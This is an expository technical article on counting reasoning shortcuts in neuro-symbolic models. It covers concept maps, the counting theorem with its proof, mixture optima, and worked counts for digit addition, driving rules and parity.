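# Counting the concept maps that satisfy a knowledge base on the training data

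## What a concept map is and why several can fit the same labels

A neuro-symbolic predictor is a machine-learning model that works in two stages. A neural network turns the raw input, such as a photograph, into a few named quantities, and fixed logical rules derive the answer from those quantities. The design is attractive because in most versions the answer is guaranteed to obey the rules, and because a person can inspect the named quantities to see where the answer came from. Training data for such models usually contain only inputs and final answers, since annotating the quantities is expensive. The quantities therefore get their meaning through the answers they lead to. Often several meanings lead to the same answers on all the training data, and only one of them is the one the rule writers intended. For a large class of tasks, one can count these alternatives exactly.

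### Two digits and their sum

The standard example is MNIST-Addition, a task that goes back to the 2018 paper on DeepProbLog, a programming language that combines neural networks with probabilistic logic. The model receives two images from MNIST, a large dataset of handwritten digits. A neural network identifies the digit in each image, and a rule adds the two digits. For images of a 4 and a 5, the training data include only the sum, 9, and not the digit in each image.

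A *concept* is a discrete intermediate variable from which the label follows. The addition task has two concepts, the left digit and the right digit, whose values form a concept vector such as (4, 5). The *knowledge base* is the set of fixed rules that link concepts to labels. Here it is the single equation "label = left digit + right digit". Any two digits have exactly one sum, so the knowledge base defines a *label function* β from concept vectors to labels, with β(4, 5) = 9.

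The equation is much less informative in the opposite direction, from labels to concepts. The *label class* C_y is the set of all concept vectors from which the rules derive the label y. For example, C_1 = {(0, 1), (1, 0)} and C_2 = {(0, 2), (1, 1), (2, 0)}. The hundred pairs of digits have only nineteen possible sums. C_0 and C_18 each have one member, while C_9 has ten.

Training does not distinguish between concept vectors in the same label class. DeepProbLog's network outputs a probability for every concept vector, and the model's probability for a label y is the sum over the vectors in C_y. Training increases the probability of the correct labels, which is at most 1 on each example. Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023) proved in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* that a model reaches this maximum on every training example exactly when it puts all its probability on concept vectors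 that satisfy the rules together with the given label. In the addition task, these are the vectors in the correct label class. For a picture of a 0 next to a 1, putting all the probability on (1, 0) therefore gives the correct label the same probability as putting it all on (0, 1).

To get something we can count, we ignore differences in handwriting. Suppose that every image determines which digit it shows, and that the network gives the same reading to all images with the same content. Then a function α from true concept vectors to predicted ones describes everything relevant about the network. We call this function the *concept map*; *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025) calls it a concept remapping. The *intended map* is the identity, under which every predicted concept equals the true one.

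Whether a map fits the training labels depends on the *training support*, the set of true concept vectors that occur in the training distribution. It is written supp(G), where G stands for the true concepts. The support contains combinations of digits, not images, so adding more images of a 0 next to a 1 does not change it. A map is an *optimal map* if β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the support, meaning that the predicted concepts always yield the correct label. If the rules are right, the intended map is optimal.

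### Two sums, two maps

The smallest case in which a wrong map is optimal appears in a workshop paper by Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, and again in a longer conference paper by Marconato, Teso and colleagues (2023), *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*. The training data contain only two kinds of example: a 0 and a 1 with the label 1, and a 0 and a 2 with the label 2. The support is {(0, 1), (0, 2)}. The network reads each image separately and applies the same function to both positions, so three numbers describe its behaviour: the reading a of a 0, the reading b of a 1 and the reading c of a 2. The labels require

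a + b = 1 and a + c = 2.

No digit is negative, so a must be 0 or 1. With a = 0 the equations give b = 1 and c = 2, which is the intended map. With a = 1 they give b = 0 and c = 1. Under this second map the pair (0, 1) becomes (1, 0) and the pair (0, 2) becomes (1, 1), and both sums come out right. There is no third solution, so exactly two maps fit. (The figure covers the three digits that occur. The digits 3 to 9 never appear in training, so nothing constrains their readings, and a count of maps on all ten digits would grow by a factor of ten for each of them.)

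The wrong map would still give correct labels on new test images of the same two pairs, but other pairs would reveal the error. For example, it maps 1 and 2 to 0 and 1, so the model outputs a sum of 1 instead of 3. Multiplication also fails, because 0 × 2 becomes 1 × 1 and the model outputs 1 instead of 0. Adding examples of 0 + 0 = 0 to the training data would have ruled out the wrong map, because they force a = 0.

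The number is as low as two because the 0 occurs in both sums, so its reading has to satisfy both equations. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026), a later overview of the field, uses a toy training set in which the sums share no digit. A 4 and a 5 have the label 9, and a 3 and a 2 have the label 5. Ten pairs of readings for the 4 and the 5 add up to 9, and six pairs for the 3 and the 2 add up to 5. The choices are independent, so there are 60 optimal maps on these four digits, and 59 of them are wrong.

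A *reasoning shortcut* is a way of predicting concepts that achieves the best possible label likelihood but differs from the intended one. This definition, from the conference paper, covers more than the wrong optimal maps, because a network can also split its probability between concept vectors. Given images of a 0 and a 1, a network that processes both images together might put half its probability on (0, 1) and half on (1, 0). Both vectors lie in C_1, so the label 1 still gets probability 1. Infinitely many other splits would give the same label probability, so counting makes sense only for deterministic shortcuts, which send each true concept vector to a single predicted vector.

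### Pedestrians read as red lights

Misreading a digit harms nobody, so Marconato and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a simplified version of a real driving task that uses dashcam images. A vehicle has to decide whether to stop or go. The network predicts whether the image contains a red light, a green light or pedestrians, and the knowledge base requires the vehicle to stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. Suppose the network classifies pedestrians as red lights and identifies green lights correctly. Every decision is still correct, because the rule requires the vehicle to stop in either case.

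The trained network causes problems when someone installs it in an autonomous ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency but must still stop for people. The table lists the four possible scenes, leaving out the green light.

| True scene | Predicted concepts | Decision under the everyday rule | Decision under the emergency rule | Correct decision in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | neither | go | go | go |
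| red light only | red light | stop | go | go |
| pedestrian only | red light | stop | **go** | stop |
| red light and pedestrian | red light | stop | **go** | stop |

The wrong map gets all four everyday decisions right. That makes the driving case worse than the two sums, where one more kind of example was enough to rule out the wrong map. Here the training data already covers all four possible scenes, and the labels still fit both the intended map and the wrong one, because the ambiguity comes from the rule.

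Even if the network is only ever used in its first vehicle, the wrong concepts spoil the explanations that made the two-stage design attractive. A person who asks why the car stopped for a pedestrian would be wrongly told that there was a red light. Marconato and colleagues point to a similar difficulty with formal verification, in which engineers try to prove statements such as "this vehicle always stops for pedestrians". If the concept called "pedestrian" does not track pedestrians, the proof doesn't show that the vehicle stops for them. They also reasonably concede that shortcuts are harmless when the only goal is accurate labels under the original rules.

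### How the count came about

Researchers ran into badly grounded concepts before they had a name for reasoning shortcuts. In one early case, SATNet, a logic solver that can serve as a layer in a neural network, had seemed to solve Sudoku puzzles from pictures. *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (Chang, Flokas and Lipson, 2023), which dates from 2020, found that SATNet's accuracy on test puzzles dropped to 0% without labels identifying the individual digit images. The drop in accuracy made this failure easy to see, whereas a reasoning shortcut is hard to notice because it leaves label accuracy intact.

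Two papers from early 2023 drew attention to the problem. The one on continual learning, where a model faces a series of tasks, introduced the term "reasoning shortcut". In one of its examples, a model must say whether two objects have the same colour. The first task shows only grey and red objects, and the second only green and blue ones. A model can do both tasks perfectly with just two colour concepts, for example by treating green as grey and blue as red. It will then fail when a green object appears with a grey one. Marconato and colleagues also reported that DeepProbLog learns such shortcuts in practice.

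The other paper, *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction* by Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), was an ICLR conference paper in 2023 and dealt with a related problem. It removed the labels from all images of a 6 and instead supplied the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 after a half turn. An "if" rule holds automatically when its condition is false. Existing training methods exploited this by discouraging the network from ever seeing a 9 in a turned image, so the rule taught the network nothing about sixes. In the addition example, by contrast, the rule applies non-trivially to every input, but the concepts that enter it are wrong. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) distinguishes the two problems as constraint satisfaction shortcuts and reasoning shortcuts proper. The count concerns only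 reasoning shortcuts proper.

The first counting formula followed in March 2023, in the workshop paper with the two sums. It applies when every combination of concepts occurs in training and the network can learn any map between concept vectors. The conference paper, published at NeurIPS later that year, contains a general theorem that gives the number of optimal maps for any training support and any restriction on the maps the network can learn.

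Numbers from different papers are not always comparable, because some totals include the intended map and others don't. The NeurIPS theorem includes it, so the total is never below one. The 2026 overview subtracts one from this total to get the number of deterministic shortcuts. Its next sentence still says that a task admits shortcuts when the result is greater than one, but that condition fits the older convention. After the subtraction, a result of one already means that there is a shortcut. From here on, "the count" means the number of optimal maps, including the intended one. A count of one therefore means that there is no deterministic shortcut. The two sums above have a count of two.

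Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, also subtract one, and by default they count only one-to-one maps, which never merge two concept values. In their opening example, the digits are 0 to 3, the readings of 0 and 3 must add up to 3, and so must the readings of 1 and 2. Each pair has four possible readings, so 16 maps fit. Eight of these are one-to-one, and subtracting one gives a "shortcut multiplicity" of 7.

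Restricting the search to one-to-one maps can change whether a task appears to have shortcuts, as well as how many maps are counted. Takemura and colleagues regard the restriction as natural for classification and argue that it loses nothing when the only question is whether the intended map is unique. That holds only if the uniqueness check covers all maps. In the task with the sums 0 + 1 and 0 + 2, the only wrong map sends both 0 and 2 to 1, so a search among one-to-one maps would miss it and the task would appear to have no shortcuts. Their software can search with or without the restriction, and a task like this one has to be searched without it.

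## The counting theorem and its proof

In their NeurIPS paper, Marconato and colleagues proved that, under two assumptions about the data, the number of optimal maps is

count = Σ_{α ∈ A} 1{ β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in supp(G) }.

The sum runs over a set A of concept maps. The expression 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 if it is false, so the sum counts the maps in A for which the statement is true.

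The formula needs a proof even though this test is just the definition of an optimal map. A network receives images rather than true concept vectors, and training only increases the probability of the correct labels. The theorem guarantees that the maps that pass the test correspond one to one to the deterministic ways of reading images that reach the highest possible likelihood.

### What the sum runs over

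The number of optimal maps can depend on A, the set of maps that the network's architecture can express. Take the driving rule with two concepts, red light and pedestrian, each 0 or 1, and suppose that all four scenes occur in training. A network that processes the whole image at once can in principle send any scene to any of the four concept vectors, so A has 4⁴ = 256 members. Only the empty road (0, 0) has the label "go", so an optimal map must send it to (0, 0). The other three scenes have the label "stop", and an optimal map can send each to any of the three "stop" vectors. There are therefore 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 optimal maps, including the one that maps every pedestrian to a red light.

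Now suppose that one network sees only the traffic lights and a second one sees only the road. Each of them turns a 0 or a 1 into a 0 or a 1, which it can do in four ways, so A shrinks to 4 × 4 = 16 maps. The empty road forces both networks to read a 0 as a 0, because a single false alarm would stop the car. Given that, the scene with only a red light forces the first network to read a 1 as a 1, and the scene with only a pedestrian does the same for the second. The count drops from 27 to 1, although the rule and the training data are the same. (For networks that see the whole input and all combinations of concepts, the sum has a closed form. With a restricted A it usually takes a search.)

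Besides A, the formula depends on the rules, through β, and on the data, through supp(G). Marconato and colleagues name the training objective as a fourth factor, because an extra term in the objective adds a condition to the test.

The total also depends on whether we define the maps beyond the support, as with the unseen digits in the two sums. If the network takes the whole image as input and no training scene has both a red light and a pedestrian, there are 3 × 3 = 9 optimal maps on the support, but 9 × 4 = 36 on all four scenes.

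### The two assumptions

Both assumptions describe how the data are generated. Each example starts with a true concept vector g and a style s. The style is independent of g and covers everything about the image that does not affect the label, such as handwriting. The concepts and the style together produce the image x, and the concepts alone produce the label y.

- **A1:** x = f(g, s), where f is invertible, and smooth in s. In words, the image shows its content unambiguously, so that someone who knows f could recover g from x.
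- **A2:** y = β(g). In words, every concept vector has exactly one label.

Digit addition satisfies both A1 and A2 if every handwritten digit is legible. A1 fails when the image does not contain enough information. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* gives the examples of a self-driving car with a partly blocked view and of planning under incomplete information. A2 fails when the same concepts can lead to different labels, for instance when two drivers react differently to the same scene.

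The proof needs A1 only to ensure that the image determines g. It doesn't use the smoothness or recover the style. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-Based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, accordingly assume only that some function recovers the concepts from the input. Their main result is an analogous count for models that also learn the rules, and it reduces to the 2023 count minus one when the rules are fixed. Other work keeps both assumptions unchanged. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025), for example, adds a third assumption about how well a network separates the concepts internally, and then counts the optima of a different type of concept extractor.

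The theorem also assumes that the model's concepts have the same possible values as the true ones, that the rules are correct, and that the likelihood is averaged over the whole data distribution. It therefore describes what unlimited data can determine, and does not estimate how many examples a real network would need.

### From images to concepts

For an image x, the network gives a concept vector c the probability p(c | x), and p(y | x) is the resulting label probability. Averaging these over all images that show the same content g gives p(c | g) and p(y | g). A concept map is the special case in which p(c | g) equals 1 for a single vector c = α(g). The count uses these averages, whereas training uses individual images, and a lemma in the paper connects the two.

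The lemma starts from an inequality. The logarithm is a concave function, so the average of several logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality). For example, suppose that the model gives the correct label probability 1 on one image of a 4 and a 5 and probability 0.5 on another. The average of the two logarithms is −0.35, while the logarithm of the average probability, 0.75, is −0.29. Applied to all images with the same content, this gives

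E[log p(y | x)] ≤ E[log p(y | g)],

where E stands for the average over the data. The left side is the training objective. The right side depends only on what the network does on average for each concept vector. It equals

−E[KL(p*(Y | g) ‖ p(Y | g))] − H(Y | G).

Here p* is the true label distribution. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one and is zero only if they agree. H(Y | G) is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the label that remains once we know the concepts. The model does not affect H(Y | G), so the right side is largest when the divergence is zero for every supported g.

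The proof has to show that a model is optimal on the left exactly when it is optimal on the right. An upper bound alone would not justify the count, because a model could reach the maximum on one side and miss it on the other.

**From left to right, using A1.** A model with the best possible likelihood reproduces the true label probabilities for (almost) every image, so the left side equals −H(Y | X), where H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about the label that remains once we know the image. Inserting this into the inequality and rearranging gives

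E[KL(p*(Y | g) ‖ p(Y | g))] ≤ H(Y | X) − H(Y | G).

The divergence on the left cannot be negative. If the difference on the right is zero, the divergence has to be zero as well, which is what we want. To show that the difference is zero, Marconato and colleagues use mutual information, I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X), which measures how much the image reveals about the label. The chain rule splits the information that image and concepts together provide about the label in two ways:

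I(Y; X) + I(Y; G | X) = I(Y; G) + I(Y; X | G).

The last term is the information the image adds about the label once the concepts are known, which is zero because the label depends on the concepts alone. The second term is the information the concepts add about the label once the image is known, which is zero because the image determines the concepts (A1). Therefore I(Y; X) = I(Y; G), so H(Y | X) = H(Y | G).

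A1 is necessary here because without it a model can be optimal on images but not on concepts. Suppose that a parked van blocks the camera's view, and that in half of these cases a pedestrian stands behind it. The label is "stop" if there is a pedestrian and "go" otherwise. The concepts determine the label, but the image leaves one bit of uncertainty. An optimal model therefore gives "stop" a probability of one half for every such image, including those with a pedestrian, where the correct value given the concepts is 1.

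**The proof from right to left uses A2.** If every concept vector has one label, both sides of the first inequality have a maximum of zero, which a model reaches when the correct label always has probability 1. Suppose a model is optimal on concepts, so p(y | g) = 1 for the correct label y. This probability is the average of p(y | x) over all images that show g. Since no p(y | x) exceeds 1, (almost) all of them must equal 1, so the model is also optimal on images.

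This argument would fail if the labels were random. If the true probability of "stop" for some scene were one half, a model could give "stop" probability 1 on half of the images and 0 on the other half. Its average would be correct even though its likelihood on individual images would be as bad as possible.

The second part of the lemma is that maps and networks correspond one-to-one. For any map α, A1 lets us build a network that recovers g from the image and outputs α(g). Conversely, by the same argument about averages, if p(c | g) = 1 for some vector c, then the network must output c with certainty for almost every image that shows g. Two different networks therefore cannot give the same deterministic map, if we ignore differences on images that never occur.

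The correspondence covers only networks that treat all images with the same content alike. For example, a network could read a 0 next to a 1 correctly when the pen strokes are thick but swap the two digits when the strokes are thin. It would be certain about every image and get every sum right. But on average it would split its probability between (0, 1) and (1, 0), so it does not define a map and is not included in the theorem's count. Images can be divided by style in endless ways, so a count that included such networks would usually be infinite.

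### Checking the labels

The theorem now follows from the lemma. A deterministic network with the map α derives the label β(α(g)) for content g with probability 1. It is optimal exactly when β(α(g)) equals the correct label β(g) for every g in the support. Counting the maps in A that satisfy this condition gives the formula.

The count does not depend on how often a concept vector occurs. Even if only one training example in a million shows a certain pair of digits, a map that gets that pair's label wrong is not optimal, because its likelihood is below the maximum. Such a rare example may have little effect on a real training run, however. The count can be zero only if the architecture cannot express the intended map.

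### Mixtures of optimal maps

Most networks do not output certainties, so a count of deterministic maps is of limited use unless it relates to the other optima. Proposition 3 of the same paper establishes that relation for models that calculate label probabilities as DeepProbLog does.

Every mixture of optimal maps is also optimal. A mixture of two optimal networks takes λ times the first network's concept probabilities plus 1 − λ times the second's, with λ between 0 and 1. The label probability is a sum of concept probabilities, so the mixture gives the correct label the probability λ · 1 + (1 − λ) · 1 = 1. If the count is two or more, there are infinitely many optimal mixtures, one for each λ, provided the model can express them.

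Under A1 and A2 the reverse is also true: every optimum is a mixture of optimal maps. An optimal network, as we saw, puts all its probability on the correct label class. The published proof ends with this observation, and a short construction completes it. For each supported g, draw one vector at random with the probabilities p(c | g). Together, the draws form a map. Every map that can come up this way is optimal, and averaging over all of them gives back the network's original probabilities. (The construction assumes that A contains all maps.)

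So a count of one identifies the concepts on the training support. If the intended map is the only optimal one, there are no other optimal maps to mix with it, and every network with the best possible likelihood classifies (almost) all training images correctly. This guarantee does not cover combinations of concepts that never occur in training. If a network's architecture allows it to process each pair of digits as a whole, it could classify every training pair correctly and still misclassify a new pair.

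The condition that the model can express the mixtures is restrictive, because DeepProbLog and many similar systems predict each concept independently, given the image. In the driving task, one mixture for a scene with only a red light gives probability one half to "only a red light" and one half to "only a pedestrian". Each concept is then present with probability one half, so a model that treats the two as independent must give each of the four combinations a probability of one quarter, including the empty road. The probability of "stop" falls to 0.75, so the model cannot express this mixture and also get the label right.

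Other mixtures cause no difficulty. For the same scene, the model can assign probability 1 to the red light and any probability to the pedestrian. This mixes "only a red light" with "a red light and a pedestrian", and the car stops in both cases.

*Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* gives the general condition. Take a group of optimal maps and collect all the vectors to which they send a given g. An independent model can mix all the maps in the group, each with positive weight, only if this collection arises from fixing some of the concepts and leaving the others free. The model can express every possible mixture of the group only if, for each g, the collection has either one member or two members that differ in a single concept. According to the paper, such cases are very rare in practice. In the driving task, some pairs of maps qualify, as the example with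 the certain red light shows, but all 27 maps together do not, because they send a red-light scene to three different vectors that have no concept value in common.

The exclusive-or rule, under which the label is 1 if two bits differ, is even more restrictive. Suppose an independent model reads both bits with the same function and reads a 0 as a 0 with probability q. For two zeros the label must be 0, so both readings have to agree, which requires q² + (1 − q)² = 1. The only solutions are q = 0 and q = 1, so an optimal model learns either the swapped reading or the correct one.

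### When the same concepts can have different labels

Without A2, optimal networks need not be mixtures of optimal maps, and a count of one no longer identifies the concepts. For example, suppose that the rules for a traffic light require "stop" at red and "go" at green and allow either at amber, and that drivers in the training data stop at half of the amber lights. DeepProbLog, in the version that Marconato and colleagues analyse, assigns equal probability to all labels that the rules allow for a concept vector, so a network that reads amber as amber predicts the correct fifty-fifty split.

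Only the intended map is optimal here. Red must always lead to "stop", so the network has to read it as red, and likewise for green. Amber must lead to "stop" half of the time, which neither red nor green does. But a network that sees an amber light can also give probability one half to red and one half to green. The labels again come out fifty-fifty, so the network has the best possible likelihood without ever recognising amber, even though either reading alone would get the labels wrong.

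If drivers stop at 70% of amber lights, no deterministic map is optimal, because reading amber as red, amber or green produces "stop" with probability 1, 0.5 or 0 respectively. The network can still match the data by mixing readings, for instance 70% red and 30% green, or 40% red and 60% amber, but every such mixture is wrong. A logical layer with the correct 70% built in would make the intended map optimal again, but the mixture of red and green would also remain optimal.

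### Three families with the same deterministic optima

The proof calculates label probabilities as DeepProbLog does, but its deterministic optima also apply to two other well-known methods. The Semantic Loss penalizes a neural network for contradicting the rules. Logic Tensor Networks use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. The table compares the versions of the three methods that the papers on reasoning shortcuts study.

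| | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the rules in training | a logical layer adds up the probabilities of the concept vectors that fit the label | a penalty, minus the logarithm of the same sum, joins an ordinary loss on the labels | a penalty, 1 minus the degree to which concepts and label satisfy the rules |
| How the model predicts a label | most probable label according to the logical layer | a neural layer, without using the rules | the label that best satisfies the rules, given the most probable concepts |
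| Predictions certain to obey the rules | yes | no | no |

Suppose a network assigns probability 1 to a single concept vector for each image, and this vector always lies in the correct label class. DeepProbLog then gives the correct label probability 1, and the sum inside the Semantic Loss is also 1, so the penalty is −log 1 = 0. Fuzzy logic agrees with ordinary logic when all inputs are exactly 0 or 1, so the degree of satisfaction in a Logic Tensor Network is 1 and its penalty is also 0. A vector from the wrong label class would fail under all three. A map is therefore optimal for all three or for none, so one count covers them all. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues extend this to abductive learning, which corrects the predicted concepts to fit the label and then trains the network on the corrected version. It leaves predicted concepts unchanged if they already fit the label,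 even if they are wrong.

The agreement ends once the network is uncertain. Marconato and colleagues demonstrate this with the rule "C₁ or C₂", which is what the driving rule amounts to for a scene with the label "stop". Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) satisfy the rule. Mix them with weights λ and 1 − λ, so that C₁ is true with probability λ and C₂ with probability 1 − λ. DeepProbLog's sum is λ + (1 − λ) = 1, and the mixture is optimal if the model can express it. The standard fuzzy version of "a or b" in Logic Tensor Networks is a + b − ab, which gives

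λ + (1 − λ) − λ(1 − λ) = 1 − λ + λ².

This is less than 1 for every λ strictly between 0 and 1, and 0.75 for an even mixture. The probability of "stop" in an independent model, given above, was also 0.75, because a + b − ab is the probability that at least one of two independent events happens. The fuzzy formula depends only on the separate probabilities of C₁ and C₂, not on how often they occur together, so the only mixtures that remain optimal for this rule are those in which one of the concepts is certain.

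Fuzzy logic can also create problems. The 2026 overview warns that for some rules the highest degree of satisfaction does not correspond to a true solution, and that logically equivalent rules can lead to different training objectives. For example, "C₁ or C₁" means the same as "C₁", but when C₁ is 0.5, the formula gives 0.75 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

Proposition 3 therefore cannot show that a count of one identifies the concepts in a Logic Tensor Network. Bortolotti and colleagues close this gap with a condition they call extremality. If two concept vectors lead to different labels, extremality requires every label to be less probable under a mixture of the two than the most probable label is under the more confident vector alone. Under this condition, together with A1 and A2, a task without deterministic shortcuts has no shortcuts. The condition holds for DeepProbLog and the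 Semantic Loss, and according to the overview also for Logic Tensor Networks with suitable fuzzy operators. The inequality has to be strict, as it is in the overview. The 2025 paper requires only that mixing does not increase the highest label probability, which would be true of any model with fixed rules and A2 because that probability is already 1 before mixing.

### When the architecture restricts the maps

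The counting formula works for any set A, but inferring correct concepts from a count of one requires more care when A is restricted. Bortolotti and colleagues prove their result for networks that can express every function from inputs to concept probabilities, and Marconato and colleagues use the same setting by default in their overview. After stating the count for a restricted class of networks, they warn that non-deterministic shortcuts may remain when the deterministic ones are gone.

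As an artificial example, suppose that a network for digit addition has a single adjustable number t between 0 and 0.5. It outputs the correct pair of digits with probability 1 − t and the swapped pair with probability t. Its only deterministic setting is t = 0, so A contains only the intended map and the count is one. But swapping two digits does not change their sum, so every other value of t also gives the correct label probability 1. The count misses these optima because the network can represent the swap only as part of a mixture with the intended map.

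Networks that read each object on its own do not have this problem, provided they can assign any reading to any object. Suppose such a network is optimal and its reading of a digit depends only on which digit it is. For each digit, we pick any reading that has positive probability. The network treats the objects independently, so every combination of the chosen readings also has positive probability and must fit the labels. The chosen readings therefore form an optimal map, and A contains it. If the network gave positive probability to more than one reading of even one digit in the training data, different picks would give different optimal maps. This is impossible when the count is one, so the network must read every digit in the training data correctly.

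## Counting when the network may read the whole input jointly

When one network receives the whole image, its reading of each object can depend on all the other objects. Such a *joint reading* does not restrict the concept map, so the set A contains every function from concept vectors to concept vectors. If every concept vector also occurs in training, the sum in the counting theorem simplifies to a product we can compute by hand. Marconato and colleagues derived this product in their workshop paper, before they had the general theorem.

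### One factor for each label

An optimal map has to send each concept vector to a vector with the same label, in other words to a member of its own label class. Joint reading adds no further condition, so the choice for one vector leaves the choices for all the others open. Write |C_y| for the number of vectors in the class C_y. Each of them can go to any of |C_y| vectors, and there are |C_y| of them to assign, so the class allows |C_y|^|C_y| combinations of choices. Choices in different classes are independent too, which gives

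count = ∏_y |C_y|^|C_y|,

where ∏ stands for the product over all labels. The driving rule with a red light and a pedestrian has one "go" vector and three "stop" vectors, and the formula returns the 1¹ · 3³ = 27 maps found earlier.

The class size is both the base and the exponent because every vector in a class needs a reading, and its possible readings are the members of that class. Large classes therefore dominate the product. One class of ten vectors contributes 10¹⁰, or ten billion, while two classes of five contribute 5⁵ · 5⁵, or just under ten million.

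The product equals one only if every label comes from exactly one concept vector. A single class with two members raises the count to 4, so the count can never be 2 or 3. Marconato and colleagues remark that tasks of this kind rarely meet the condition. When a task does meet it, anyone who knows the rules can infer the concepts from each label, so the labels are equivalent to concept annotations.

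Readers who look up the formula will find two misprints. In the appendix of the NeurIPS paper, Marconato and colleagues give the condition for an optimal map as β(α(g)) = α(g) (equation 82), which equates a label with a concept vector. The right side should be β(g), as in the theorem. The other misprint is in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* by Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), the paper on rsbench, a collection of test tasks for reasoning shortcuts. Its formula includes the factor |C_y|^|C_y| once for every concept vector instead of once for every label. For the driving rule this would give 27³ = 19,683 optimal maps, although only 256 maps exist. A product over concept vectors needs the factor |C_y| without the exponent.

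### Exclusive or and parity

The exclusive-or rule for two bits has the label classes C_0 = {(0, 0), (1, 1)} and C_1 = {(0, 1), (1, 0)}. There are 4⁴ = 256 maps from the four concept vectors to themselves. Within each class, an optimal map can leave both vectors in place, swap them, send both to the first or send both to the second. These four options per class give 2² · 2² = 16 optimal maps, and 15 of them are shortcuts.

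In their overview, Marconato and colleagues write out one of the shortcuts:

| True bits | Correct label | Predicted bits | Label from the predicted bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

The first predicted bit is always 0, and the second always equals the label. The network has in effect computed the exclusive or, and the rule only combines the result with 0. Joint reading allows this kind of shortcut for any rule, because the network can compute the label and then output one fixed concept vector for it. The logical layer still guarantees that the label and concepts agree, but the concepts contain no information beyond the label.

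Another of the 15 shortcuts flips both bits, so that (0, 1) becomes (1, 0) and (0, 0) becomes (1, 1). It loses no information, and it is the only shortcut that remains if the same function must read each bit separately.

Parity extends the rule to more bits: the label is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. With three bits, each label class has four members, so 4⁴ · 4⁴ = 65,536 of the 8⁸ = 16,777,216 maps are optimal. With k bits there are 2^k concept vectors, half of them in each class. Every vector then has 2^(k−1) possible readings, and the count is

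(2^(k−1))^(2^k) = 2^((k−1)·2^k).

| Bits | Concept vectors | All maps | Optimal maps | Optimal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 in 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 256 | 16 | 1 in 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 16,777,216 | 65,536 | 1 in 256 |
| 4 | 16 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 1 in 65,536 |

As the bit string gets longer, more maps fit the labels, even though they make up a smaller share of all maps. A map chosen at random has to land in the correct half for each of the 2^k vectors, which happens with probability 2^(−2^k), but the total number of maps grows faster than this share shrinks. Collecting more data doesn't reduce the count, because the formula already assumes that the training data contain every combination of bits.

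Under joint reading, parity has the lowest count of any rule that sorts the eight three-bit vectors into two labels, despite its reputation as an especially ambiguous rule. An uneven split always gives a larger product: 84,375 for classes of three and five, 186,624 for two and six, and 823,543 for one and seven, which is the split for the rule "the label is 1 if all three bits are 1". Bortolotti and colleagues found the opposite order with the counting software in rsbench, getting 6 for the "all three" rule and 24 for parity. By default, that software counts only maps where each true bit influences a single predicted bit. Which of two rules is more ambiguous can therefore depend on the architecture, so a joint count is a poor guide to the ranking for a network that reads objects one at a time.

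### Adding two digits

In MNIST-Addition, the sum 0 comes from one pair of digits, the sum 1 from two pairs, and so on up to the sum 9, which comes from ten. After that the classes shrink again, down to one pair for the sum 18. Each size from 1 to 9 therefore occurs twice and the size 10 once, so

count = (1¹ · 2² · 3³ · … · 9⁹)² · 10¹⁰ ≈ 4.7 × 10⁷⁸.

There are 100¹⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ maps on the hundred pairs. The labels rule out all but a tiny fraction of them, but far too many remain to list.

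One optimal map reads every pair (a, b) as (b, a), so it is correct only on the ten pairs of equal digits. Each of the 90 pairs of different digits can independently be swapped or left alone, so 2⁹⁰, or about 1.2 × 10²⁷, optimal maps give the right two digits for every pair, though not necessarily in the right order.

That number is huge, but it is a tiny part of 4.7 × 10⁷⁸. Nearly all optimal maps get the digits wrong for at least one pair. For example, a map can read every pair with a sum s up to 9 as (0, s) and every other pair as (9, s − 9). A 3 and a 4 then become a 0 and a 7, while an 8 and a 5 become a 9 and a 4. This map remains optimal even if all hundred pairs occur in training. Bortolotti and colleagues are therefore wrong about joint reading when they write in the rsbench paper that once the training data cover all sums from 0 to 18, the only remaining shortcuts come from the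 order of the digits. They are right that reading the digits separately is a remedy, because the count falls to one if the same function reads both positions and all pairs occur.

It is hard to tell from a number like 10⁷⁸ how bad the situation is, because the exponent grows with the number of concept vectors. Taking the hundredth root gives about 6.1, so the labels leave each pair of digits with roughly six possible readings on (geometric) average. Another way to make the number tangible is to pick one of the optimal maps at random, with equal probability for each. It reads a given pair correctly with probability 1/|C_y|, where y is the sum. A class has |C_y| pairs, so it contributes one correct reading on average, whatever its size. The expected number of correctly read concept vectors is therefore simply the number of labels: 19 of the hundred pairs of digits, or two of the eight vectors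 in three-bit parity. (Training does not pick optimal maps with equal probability, so this measures what the labels determine and does not predict what a network will learn.)

### When some combinations never occur in training

The formula needs only a small change if the training data lack some concept vectors. A vector g in the support still has to go to a member of its own label class, C_β(g). A vector outside the support can go anywhere, because no training label depends on it. If C is the set of all concept vectors and u is the number of unsupported ones, then

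count = ∏_{g ∈ supp(G)} |C_β(g)| · |C|^u.

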